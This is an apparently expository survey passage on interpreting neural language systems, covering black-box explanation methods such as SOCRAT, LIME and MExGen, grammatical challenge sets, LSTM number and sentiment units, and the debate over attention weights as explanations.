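The probability is high in the four rows where "Unterricht" appears and low in the other two, so these weights fit the data and link "class" to "Unterricht". Likewise, "freuten" appears exactly when "forward" does. But six variants are too few to identify every link. "They", "to" and "sie" occur in every row, so the regression cannot show which of the two English words produces "sie". Inflected forms also count as different words. "Seinen" disappears when "class" becomes "history", although "his" remains, because German changes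 the ending to match the noun.

The last step turns the links into groups. SOCRAT divides the words so that the links it has to cut between groups have as little total weight as possible, while allowing for the margins of error:

cost = Σ θ_ij y_ij + the largest total of u_ij y_ij over any Γ links

Here y_ij is 1 if the link crosses between groups and 0 otherwise, u_ij is the link's margin of error, and Γ is the number of links that may be as strong as their margins allow. Suppose the choice is between cutting a link of 1.0 ± 0.2 and one of 0.8 ± 1.5. Without the margins, the program would cut the second link because it is weaker. With Γ = 1, the strengths to compare are 1.2 and 2.3, so the program cuts the first link and keeps the second, which might be strong. It then ranks the groups, starting with those that have the weakest links to other words.

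### How well SOCRAT worked

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested SOCRAT on a task with known answers. Their black box was a pronunciation dictionary with about 130,000 entries, which converts "vowels", for example, into the sounds V, AW, AH, L and Z. They used real words at most two letter changes away from the original as variants. For 100 entries, they labelled by hand which letters produce which sounds, then compared SOCRAT's links with the labels. Its error rate was about ten points higher than that of a specialised alignment program trained on the whole dictionary, which is a good result given that SOCRAT used only each word's variants. The result supports the regression and the grouping but does not test the autoencoder, which they did not use here.

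They then explained English–German translations from Microsoft's Azure service, an LSTM-era network with attention from the OpenNMT library, and a native German speaker who translated the same 100 variants of each sentence. The three translated the sentence about the class differently, but SOCRAT found much the same two phrases in all of them. The links were stronger for the human translator, which the researchers suggest may be because the person remembered earlier variants and translated more consistently. The instructions may also have strengthened links between single words, because they told the person to translate word for word as far as possible when a variant had no direct translation.

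SOCRAT's groups broadly agreed with the OpenNMT network's attention weights, and SOCRAT correctly traced an unknown-word marker in the output to "appeals". This is limited support, because researchers dispute whether attention weights show what drives the output, and the comparison covered only a few sentences, which were judged by eye.

SOCRAT can reveal when a model's good answer was lucky. One example used a deliberately weak dialogue system, a recurrent encoder-decoder with attention trained on about 14 million exchanges from film subtitles. To "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" the system replied "I don't know". Although this reply seems to show some understanding, SOCRAT found that hardly anything in the question except "What" and "you" affected it, so the system had probably memorised a stock answer to questions of that form.

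In the most convincing test, the researchers planted a fault in the training data. They took about 6,000 English–French pairs in which the French used the informal "tu" and put "However" at the start of the English. They then trained a translator on these and a million pairs without "however" in the English. It translated "However, you might think this is good" with "Tu peux penser", and SOCRAT linked "However" to both "tu" and "peux". When they queried the translator once more without "However", it switched to the formal register, which confirmed that the regression had identified a real cause.

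Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also looked at gender in Azure's French translations. English phrases about doctors, professors and talented people tended to become masculine, and those about charming people, dancers and nurses feminine. SOCRAT linked "charming" to "danseuse" (a female dancer) and "doctor" to the masculine "ce" (this). In a plural sentence that required no choice of gender, the links between words in different parts of the sentence were much weaker. The link from "doctor" to "ce" has a grammatical explanation, because "médecin" is a masculine noun and requires "ce", although they describe both links as having none. The link from "charming" to "danseuse" is better evidence of a stereotype, because the adjective doesn't grammatically determine the dancer's sex. Comparing the translations of "this talented dancer" and "this charming dancer" would be a more direct test.

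### Test sentences built around a rule

SOCRAT looks for the input words that led to a particular translation. Another black-box approach measures how often a system follows a rule of grammar, using sentences in which simple shortcuts give the wrong answer.

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tests LSTMs on subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must be plural because "keys" is, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The paper calls such a misleading noun an attractor. A system that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun would be wrong whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor, as it is here.

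An LSTM classifier with 50 units and no decoder was trained to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The sentences came from Wikipedia, with about 1.2 million held back for testing. For comparison, another LSTM received only the common nouns in each sentence.

| Test sentences | Errors, all words | Errors, nouns only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83% | 4.2% |
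| Last noun before the verb is an attractor | 5.4–6.5% | 46.4% |
| Four attractors | 17.6% | Up to 84% |

The first row shows that ordinary sentences are a weak test of grammar, since the nouns alone are enough to get about 95% of them right. On the hard sentences, the gap is so wide that the full network must be using something besides the nouns. Its errors suggest that it depends heavily on small grammatical words. With one attractor inside a relative clause, the error rate was 9.9% if a word like "that" introduced the clause and 25% if nothing did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". The network also tended to predict a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", perhaps because it treated "drives" as a plural noun.

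The same LSTM design did much worse when trained as a language model. It gave the wrong verb form a higher probability in 6.78% of all sentences and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A far larger LSTM language model from Google, with 8,192 units in each of its two layers, was still wrong 28.5% of the time on sentences with a single attractor, compared with 32.6% for the small language model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can learn agreement but do not learn it well enough from predicting the next word.

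Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, brought this kind of test to recurrent translators. His test set, LingEval97, has about 97,000 contrastive pairs. Each consists of a correct German translation and a copy with one error, such as "werden" (plural) for "wird" (singular) in a sentence about a plan that will be approved. The translator scores both, given the English source X:

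score(Y | X) = (1 / |Y|) Σ_i log p(y_i | X, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

A network passes if it scores the correct version higher than the incorrect one. Sennrich compared three GRU encoder-decoders with attention. One read and wrote word pieces, one read word pieces and wrote characters, and one read and wrote characters.

| Test | Pieces to pieces | Pieces to characters | Characters to characters |
|---|---|---|---|
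| BLEU, 2016 test set | 26.7 | 26.0 | 26.2 |
| Agreement, subject next to verb | 95.2% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Agreement, more than 15 words apart | 90.7% | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Spelling of names absent from the training data | 96.1% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Detecting a missing negation | 91.5% | 88.4% | 89.3% |

The three systems have similar BLEU scores, but the character-based ones are clearly worse at subject-verb agreement over long distances. A decoder that writes characters goes through many more steps between subject and verb, so it has to retain the subject's number for longer. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. They also show that the character-based systems are better at copying unfamiliar names.

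A contrastive test needs only the scores a system returns, so it can also compare different designs. *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) used the 35,105 agreement pairs in LingEval97, along with pairs that test ambiguous words, such as the German "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a line of people. According to the review *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), recurrent, convolutional and transformer translators did about equally well on LingEval97, and recurrent translators were particularly competitive on long-distance agreement.

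### Scores and actual translations

Testing with contrastive pairs requires the probability that the network gives to a translation someone else wrote, but many commercial services return only text. The network's preference between two given sentences may also differ from what it would write itself. In one of Sennrich's examples, the footballer Robert Lewandowski had the best chances in the first half of a match. The human translation puts the object first, and the character-based network gave a higher probability to a version of it with an incorrect plural verb. When the network translated the sentence itself, it used normal word order and the correct verb.

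Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading minimal pairs can be by testing for errors that translators almost never make, such as replacing a noun with "Ding", the German for "thing". They used transformers, including small ones trained on a larger model's translations. On pairs built from human translations, the small models scored the version with "Ding" higher 5.3% of the time, which would wrongly suggest that they tend to make this error. On pairs built from machine translations, whose wording is closer to the models' own output, this fell to 1.3%. For a real type of error, dropping the negative prefix "un-", the figure fell from 21.7% to 6.1%.

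Recurrent translators also score human wording that they might never produce, so the absolute figures in Sennrich's earlier test may overstate their errors. The drop over long distances is harder to dismiss this way because all three systems scored the same human sentences, although each system still assigns higher probabilities to some wordings than to others.

In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) had people judge translations directly. They wrote 108 short English sentences, each built around one difference between English and French. Three bilingual judges answered a yes-or-no question about each translation, ignoring errors unrelated to that question. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the question was whether the French verb agreed with its subject. All three judges agreed on 89% of the outputs.

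They compared a phrase-based system, a GRU encoder-decoder with attention trained on the same data, and Google's much larger neural system of December 2016:

| Difficulty (number of sentences) | Phrase-based | GRU | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement past other nouns (3) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Preposition left at the end, as in "whom he was dancing with" (6) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reversed roles, as in "John misses Mary" → "Mary manque à John" (3) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
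| Common idioms (6) | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| All sentences (108) | 31% | 53% | 68% |

A phrase-based system with extra French training text scored 36.5 BLEU, close to the GRU's 36.9, but got only 32% of the challenge sentences right. Systems with similar BLEU scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle grammar. The results for single difficulties are much less certain, because when a difficulty is tested with three sentences, one lucky translation raises the score by 33 percentage points.

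A challenge set is easy to rerun when a provider changes its system. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) describes 506 sentences that researchers submitted to Google and DeepL in October 2017 and again in January 2018. The researchers judged the translations themselves, which they call less than ideal, and published the data so that others could check.

### Problems with the variants

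A person writing test sentences can keep them natural, but SOCRAT and LIME generate theirs automatically, and the quality of their explanations depends on those sentences. At high values of the scale α, SOCRAT's autoencoder turned the sentence about the class into "What having they: visit to his language?" A translator's output for that sentence is little evidence of how it treats the original. Ablation has the same problem when zeroing a unit puts the network in a state it never reached in training.

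Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, tried to remove this problem for classifiers. They choose which words to keep and have a large language model fill the gaps with fluent text, once for each choice. Half of the fillings should preserve the classifier's decision and half should reverse it. They compared this with deleting words and with LLiMe, a method that has a language model paraphrase the text freely. For 150 texts, they measured how often a word that people had marked as important ranked above one that they hadn't, where 0.5 is chance:

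| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (deletes words) | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe (paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM (fills gaps) | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated Gradients (needs the network's gradients) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |

Fluency alone isn't enough, since paraphrasing did worse than deletion on sentiment. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases changing vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the linear model can't separate their effects. SOCRAT's autoencoder has the same weakness, since "You felt they looked forward to that class" changes three words at once.

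However, an explanation that agrees with people may not be faithful to the classifier. A classifier may rely on words that no person would choose, such as "Posting", and a correct explanation would then score badly. The language model can also predict which words people find important, and Mihaila and colleagues instruct it to concentrate on those when it tries to reverse a decision, so some of the agreement may come from the language model rather than the classifier. They tested the method only on transformer classifiers, not on systems that generate text.

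Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, judge an explanation by passing the words it highlights to a simple second classifier and counting how often it reaches the same decision as the first. This doesn't require people to say which words matter. On recurrent classifiers, words selected by attention did better than those selected by erasure or gradients. But this measure doesn't establish faithfulness either, because the second classifier can infer the decision from a word even if the first never used it.

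### Word order and combinations

SOCRAT's regression uses which words are present but not their order. "John misses Mary" and "Mary misses John" give it identical inputs, so it must predict the same French for both. A translator needs word order to use "manquer" correctly, and the challenge sentences of Isabelle and colleagues test this. The two kinds of method complement each other here, although a researcher has to suspect a problem with word order before writing sentences to test it.

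The weights alone can also fail to show how input words combine. Suppose two input words each have a weight of 4 for some output word, and the words that never change contribute a constant. If the constant is −6, the output word needs both input words, because its probability is sigmoid(2) = 0.88 with both and sigmoid(−2) = 0.12 with one. If the constant is −2, either word is enough, because one alone gives 0.88. A diagram of the links would look the same in both cases.

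One can tell these cases apart by measuring the interaction, which in its simplest form is

interaction = P(both) − P(first only) − P(second only) + P(neither)

This comes to 0.64 when the output needs both words and −0.64 when either will do. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical. *SPEX* (2025) finds the important combinations without checking every one. In a text of 128 sentences, it picked out the three that people had marked as jointly necessary. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) cut the number of queries to a tenth by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reading the combinations from the trees. On four datasets, it reproduced the outputs of large language models about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. Both methods need only masked inputs and the resulting outputs,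 so they could also work on recurrent translators, though neither was built for them.

### How far the variants should stray

The explanation also depends on how many variants the program draws and how much they differ. If SOCRAT's α is too low, most variants keep most of the words, and the regression can't separate the words' effects, as with "they" and "to" in the example. If α is too high, the variants stop making sense. *Focus-LIME* (2026) notes that a large range of variants can also make explanations of long texts unfaithful, and uses a substitute model to narrow the range.

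SOCRAT's margins of error partly address this problem by showing which links are based on too little data, and the grouping step takes these margins into account. But they can't correct for an autoencoder that always changes "his" and "class" together, or that never makes the one substitution that matters. The best remedy is to treat each link as a guess and test it with a new sentence, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did by removing "However". This takes one more query and works on any system.

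### Methods for newer text generators

Most recent black-box methods are for large language models, which are transformers. One practical reason is that the strongest models are often available only as a paid service. *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (2021) had already adapted black-box explanation to chatbots, but the newer methods also have to handle prompts of many sentences.

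In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) meet LIME's original requirement of a single number by using a function, which they call a scalarizer, to turn each new output into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, this can be the average log probability of the original output given the changed input. If the model returns only text, it can be the similarity between the new output and the original. Their program, MExGen, saves queries by scoring whole sentences first and then splitting only the important ones into phrases or words. It also changes only a few parts at a time, so the variants stay close to the original.

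The researchers tested MExGen on three transformer encoder-decoders that summarised articles or answered questions. They changed the parts of the input that each method ranked highest, up to a fifth of the text, and plotted how much the output score fell. For one summariser, the area under this curve was 14.7 for MExGen's version of LIME and 10.7 for a standard method from the SHAP library. For question answering, the areas were 61.2 and 59.4. Changing one part at a time, without fitting a model, gave 14.1 for the summariser and 59.9 for question answering. This simpler method therefore achieved most of the LIME version's advantage over the SHAP method for the summariser, but less than a third of it for question answering.

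In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners judged the explanations based on text similarity more faithful than those based on log probabilities, although log probabilities had been the more dependable choice in the automatic tests. People may therefore be poor judges of which explanation is faithful. Because MExGen reduces the whole output to one number, it can show that "However" affected a translation but not, as SOCRAT can, that it affected "tu" in particular.

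*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) also fits a simple model to the outputs for slightly edited prompts. It measures how much each edit changes the prompt's meaning using Word Mover's Distance, which is small when the new words are close in meaning to the old ones. Replacing "class" with "lesson" would count as a smaller change than replacing it with "cities", although both edits replace one word.

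*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a transformer as a stand-in for the black box and uses this stand-in to find which sentences of a prompt most influenced a chosen part of the response. This saves money because explaining a response requires no further queries to the original model, but any difference between the stand-in and the original becomes an error in the explanation. The paper also rejects the cheapest alternative, asking the model to explain itself, because the answer comes from the same process the researcher is trying to check.

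## Whether a readable unit or attention weight drives the output

A researcher who finds a unit that tracks sentence length, or an attention weight that picks out the right source word, may assume without testing that it helps produce the network's output. Black-box methods avoid this mistake because they use only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers have tested the assumption for a handful of units and for attention weights by changing or removing the signal.

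### Two units that store grammatical number

The most thorough test of single units is in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, by Lakretz and colleagues (2019). Their language model is a single network, with no separate encoder and decoder. It has two layers of 650 LSTM units and predicts each next word in a text. They wanted to know how it makes a verb agree with its subject when another noun comes between them, as in "the boy near the cars greets the guy".

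The team filled fixed sentence patterns with different words, making 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The model passed a sentence if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The team then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test. Only removing unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences. A dash in the table means a drop of less than 10%.

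| Test sentences | Intact | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
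| Sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | – | 75.3 |

Removing unit 988 hurts performance only when the subject is singular, and removing unit 776 only when it is plural. This pattern is better evidence of each unit's specific role than the size of either drop, because general damage to the network would have affected both kinds of sentence. Removing the singular unit barely matters on ordinary text, as the last row shows, so a researcher testing only on such text could easily miss it. Lakretz and colleagues replicated the key findings in networks with other random starting points and settings.

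### How the units hold on to the number

Each unit's cell value follows the usual LSTM rule, c_t = f c_(t-1) + i g, and the gates of both units behave much as an engineer might have designed them. For the singular unit and "the boy near the cars greets", the steps are:

1. At "boy", the forget gate clears the old content and the input gate opens, so the cell takes on a negative value that stands for a singular subject.
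2. During "near the cars", the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, which keeps "cars" from overwriting the value.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's weights to singular and plural verb forms differ in such a way that a negative value favours the singular ones.

A made-up example shows how well this protects the value. Suppose the cell holds −1.2 after "boy", and the forget gate then stays at 0.98 and the input gate at 0.02. Since g lies between −1 and 1, the cell will hold between −1.19 and −1.07 three words later, whatever those words are. If both gates stayed at 0.5, it could hold between −1.03 and 0.73, and a plural noun could reverse its sign.

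In the real units, unlike the ideal ones, the input gate is still partly open at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

The gates need a signal for when to open and close, so the team looked for units that track sentence structure. They used regression to predict, from the hidden state, how many phrases are still open at each word, and balanced the data so that a word's position did not predict this number. The regression reached an R-squared of 0.85 on held-out data and relied most on a small set of units. Removing these units lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than removing random sets of the same size did, although the result was only marginally significant for one type of sentence.

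One of these units, number 1150, rises from the subject to the main verb and drops right afterwards, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above average, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which is what storing a value requires.

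The case for unit 1150 is weaker than for the two number units. The survey of all 1,300 units included removing it alone, which did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance. The evidence that it acts as a controller comes from its activity and its weights. Setting it to a negative value in the middle of a sentence would test this directly. If it is a controller, the number units should then lose the subject's number.

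### What the other units do

Removing any single unit did not matter for easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", which suggests that other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to recover the subject's number from the whole network except units 776 and 988. They trained it on the states at the subject and tested it on later words, using sentences in which the two nouns differ in number. The classifier worked until the word before the second noun, but at the second noun its predictions were almost exactly reversed, so these other units encode the number of the latest noun rather than the subject's. Classifiers that used only one of the two number units stayed accurate throughout.

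The team identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on easy sentences more than removing ten random units did in 1,000 trials. The network thus has a distributed code that works when the verb is close to its subject and a pair of specialised units for when it is farther away, so whether unit 988 drives the choice of verb depends on the sentence.

### Selective units in image networks

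*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Morcos and colleagues (2018), seems to support the opposite conclusion. They found that units with a clear preference don't matter more than the rest. They tested three image-recognition networks, none of which was recurrent or processed text: a feed-forward network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet.

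The measure of preference was class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the image class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8, while one with averages of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.11.

Morcos and colleagues removed units and measured how the damage correlated with the selectivity scores. In the digit network the correlation was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. The results were much the same with mutual information, which can also be high for units that respond to several classes. They conclude that trying to understand networks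 through their most selective units may be misleading.

It also suggests why good networks might not depend on such units. Among 200 networks that differed only in their random starting points, data order and learning rate, removing units harmed the five that did best on new images less than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorise random labels were harmed even more.

Zhou and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Across units, higher selectivity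 went with a larger drop in the worst-affected class. The largest drop among 365 classes will always be fairly large, but chance would not explain why the damaged classes match the pictures that activate the unit. Removing the singular unit likewise has little effect on average but a severe effect on the sentences that need it.

The two studies also worked in opposite directions. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose removal hurt performance and then found they could read them, whereas Morcos and colleagues started with selective units and tested whether removing them hurt performance. A network with a few readable units that are important and many that are not would produce both results.

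Selectivity for a class is also narrower than readability. The quotation cell that Karpathy and colleagues describe responds to a feature of the input, not to one of the network's possible answers, and Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features. Their result is a good reason not to assume that a readable unit matters, but it is weak evidence that readable units in recurrent networks do not matter.

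### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent language model to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. The model, an LSTM variant with one layer of 4,096 units, again had no encoder-decoder split. When they trained a classifier on its final state to tell positive from negative reviews, one unit, the sentiment neuron, stood out. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

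Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. At 1, the network wrote positive reviews ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it wrote mostly negative ones. Some of the negative samples also contained praise. The researchers suggest this may reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one. The unit can therefore influence the output, but the paper prints only a few samples for each setting, gives no success rate and does not compare the unit with others. Holding the unit at one extreme for an entire review is also unnatural, since its value normally rises and falls with the text.

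Radford and colleagues inferred from the accuracy figures that the unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. The classifiers that Donnelly and Roegiest trained without the unit, described earlier, are evidence against this. So is another of their tests, in which some other units rivalled the sentiment unit when a classifier used them alone.

Donnelly and Roegiest also examined what the final state represents by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in a set of short film reviews. This reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used the final state of all units from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole review stayed at about 89%. For the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word hardly affected accuracy, but ten reduced it to between 50% and 54%. A final state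 that predicts the sentiment of a review may mostly reflect how the review ends. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, although the test used all units together.

Radford and colleagues steered the output with the sentiment unit, but neither they nor Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the running network. Lakretz and colleagues removed the number units but do not report setting unit 988 to its plural value to see whether the verb changes. Bau and colleagues also used steering, altering a tense unit in a translator. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used interventions to show that sentiment affects the output along a single direction, which need not coincide with any one unit.

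### Attention weights in classifiers

People reading a plot of attention weights treat a weight on a state as a weight on a word, but in a bidirectional network each state can reflect the whole text. Attention weights can therefore be misread, even though their known function makes them seem safer to interpret than hidden units.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. They used bidirectional LSTMs with attention that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. None had a decoder that generates a sequence. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

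They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by the effect of deleting the word, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For IMDB reviews, τ averaged about 0.30, which means that the two rankings put about 65% of word pairs in the same order, where chance is 50%. The τ between attention weights and gradients was 0.37, and it rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processed each word separately.

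They then kept the hidden states as they were and shuffled the attention weights 100 times. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste", and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling typically changed this by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differ most from the original ones while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged:

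maximise JSD(α′, α), keeping ½ Σ_y |p′(y) − p(y)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of attention weights are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they put weight on entirely different words. The search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. For the film review, it found weights that emphasise "was" instead of "waste" and give the same prediction of 0.01.

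Attention weights can have little effect on the output when each of the LSTM's hidden states already reflects the whole text. Suppose a classifier scores each hidden state, averages the scores using the attention weights, and applies a sigmoid to get the probability that a review is positive. If three states all reflect the sentiment of the whole review, their scores might be −4.2, −4.0 and −3.9, and the probability would lie between 0.015 and 0.020 whatever the weights were. If each state reflected only its own word, the scores might be −8, 0 and 0, and moving all the weight away from the first word would raise the probability to 0.5.

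The main exception was a network trained to detect diabetes from hospital records. When it predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace think these predictions depend on a few telltale words.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the rank correlations convincing but not the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, and it might never produce the ones the search found. The search also had too much freedom, because it could choose hundreds of weights separately for each text but had to preserve only one number. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

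"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the networks needed attention at all, by training LSTMs whose attention weights were always equal. On two sets of news articles, these did almost as well as LSTMs with learned attention weights, so those tasks could reveal little about attention. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained a classifier that processes each word in isolation and gave it fixed weights from different sources. The table shows F1 scores, which measure accuracy on the positive class, with 1 being perfect.

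| Classifier and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Single words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Single words, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Single words, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
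| Single words, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights it learned for itself, so they do pick out words that matter for the task. The adversarial weights in the last row were mostly useless to it. They came from a fairer version of the search, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second LSTM to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words:

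loss = ½ Σ_y |p′(y) − p(y)| − λ KL(α′ ‖ α)

KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how much that difference counts. This adversary has to use the same rule to compute its weights from every text. It still succeeded, though less dramatically than the text-by-text search. On IMDB reviews, one version scored 0.906 with weights that differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.405.

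Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation of a prediction, but they hold that it can still provide a plausible one. Their test with the simple classifier has the same limit as a probe. It shows that the weights contain useful information about the words, but not that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words. Jain and Wallace have the stronger argument about what drives the output of recurrent classifiers, with exceptions such as the diabetes records.

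Later work has narrowed the claim somewhat. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found that words with the highest attention weights generally influence the output more than those with the lowest, but that many words must be removed before the decision changes. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tested the trained adversary on question answering and sentence inference, where it failed to produce different weights. Results from two-way classification may therefore exaggerate how arbitrary attention is.

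Another response is to change the network. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, add a training objective for individual words and report that this makes attention in recurrent classifiers more credible as an explanation. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a related modification by Mohankumar and colleagues that reduces repetition among the states of different words. This should help if repetition makes the weights interchangeable, as in the example with three similar scores.

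### Attention weights in translators

A translation model chooses each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so which source position it attends to should matter more than it would for a yes-or-no decision. Researchers have usually judged the model's attention by word alignment, which matches each translated word to its source word.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared the attention of GRU encoder-decoders with the output of a standard alignment program. In five translation directions, for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words, the largest attention weight fell on the source word that the program had chosen. From German to English, the figure was only 14.9%. In an example they plotted, the attention appeared to be off by one position throughout, yet the translations were good. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation. The encoder may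 have stored much of the information about each word in the state at a neighboring position, which a bidirectional network can do. A reader of the plot would then link nearly every output word to the wrong source word.

German itself does not explain why attention matched word alignment so poorly for Koehn and Knowles. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) also studied German–English translation, using LSTMs that read in one direction and 508 hand-aligned sentences. In its better network, 54% of the total attention weight fell on the aligned words, compared with 16.0% by a similar measure for Koehn and Knowles. The share was 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles such as "off" and "up". Yet the network predicted verbs more accurately than nouns on average. Much of the remaining weight for verbs went to adverbs, auxiliary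 verbs, subjects and objects, which can all help to choose the right verb form. A mismatch with alignment is therefore not necessarily an error. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that attention models alignment only imperfectly.

Alignment shows whether attention looks sensible to a person, but not whether the output depends on it. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested for this dependence in a German-to-English LSTM encoder-decoder. At each step they changed the attention weights, checked whether the network still produced the same word, and then restored the weights so that later words were unaffected. They counted content words, such as nouns and verbs, separately from function words, which here include punctuation and the end-of-sentence symbol.

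| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them, moving the largest | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three leaves the word unchanged | 68% | 21% |
| Keep only the largest | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the largest and spread the rest evenly | 86% | 86% |
| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |

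Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention cannot reliably explain a translation network's decisions. When translating one sentence, the network produced "accessible" whether it attended to "verfügbar" (available) or to "alle" (all). They note that 68% and 21% are minimums, since other weights might have preserved more words.

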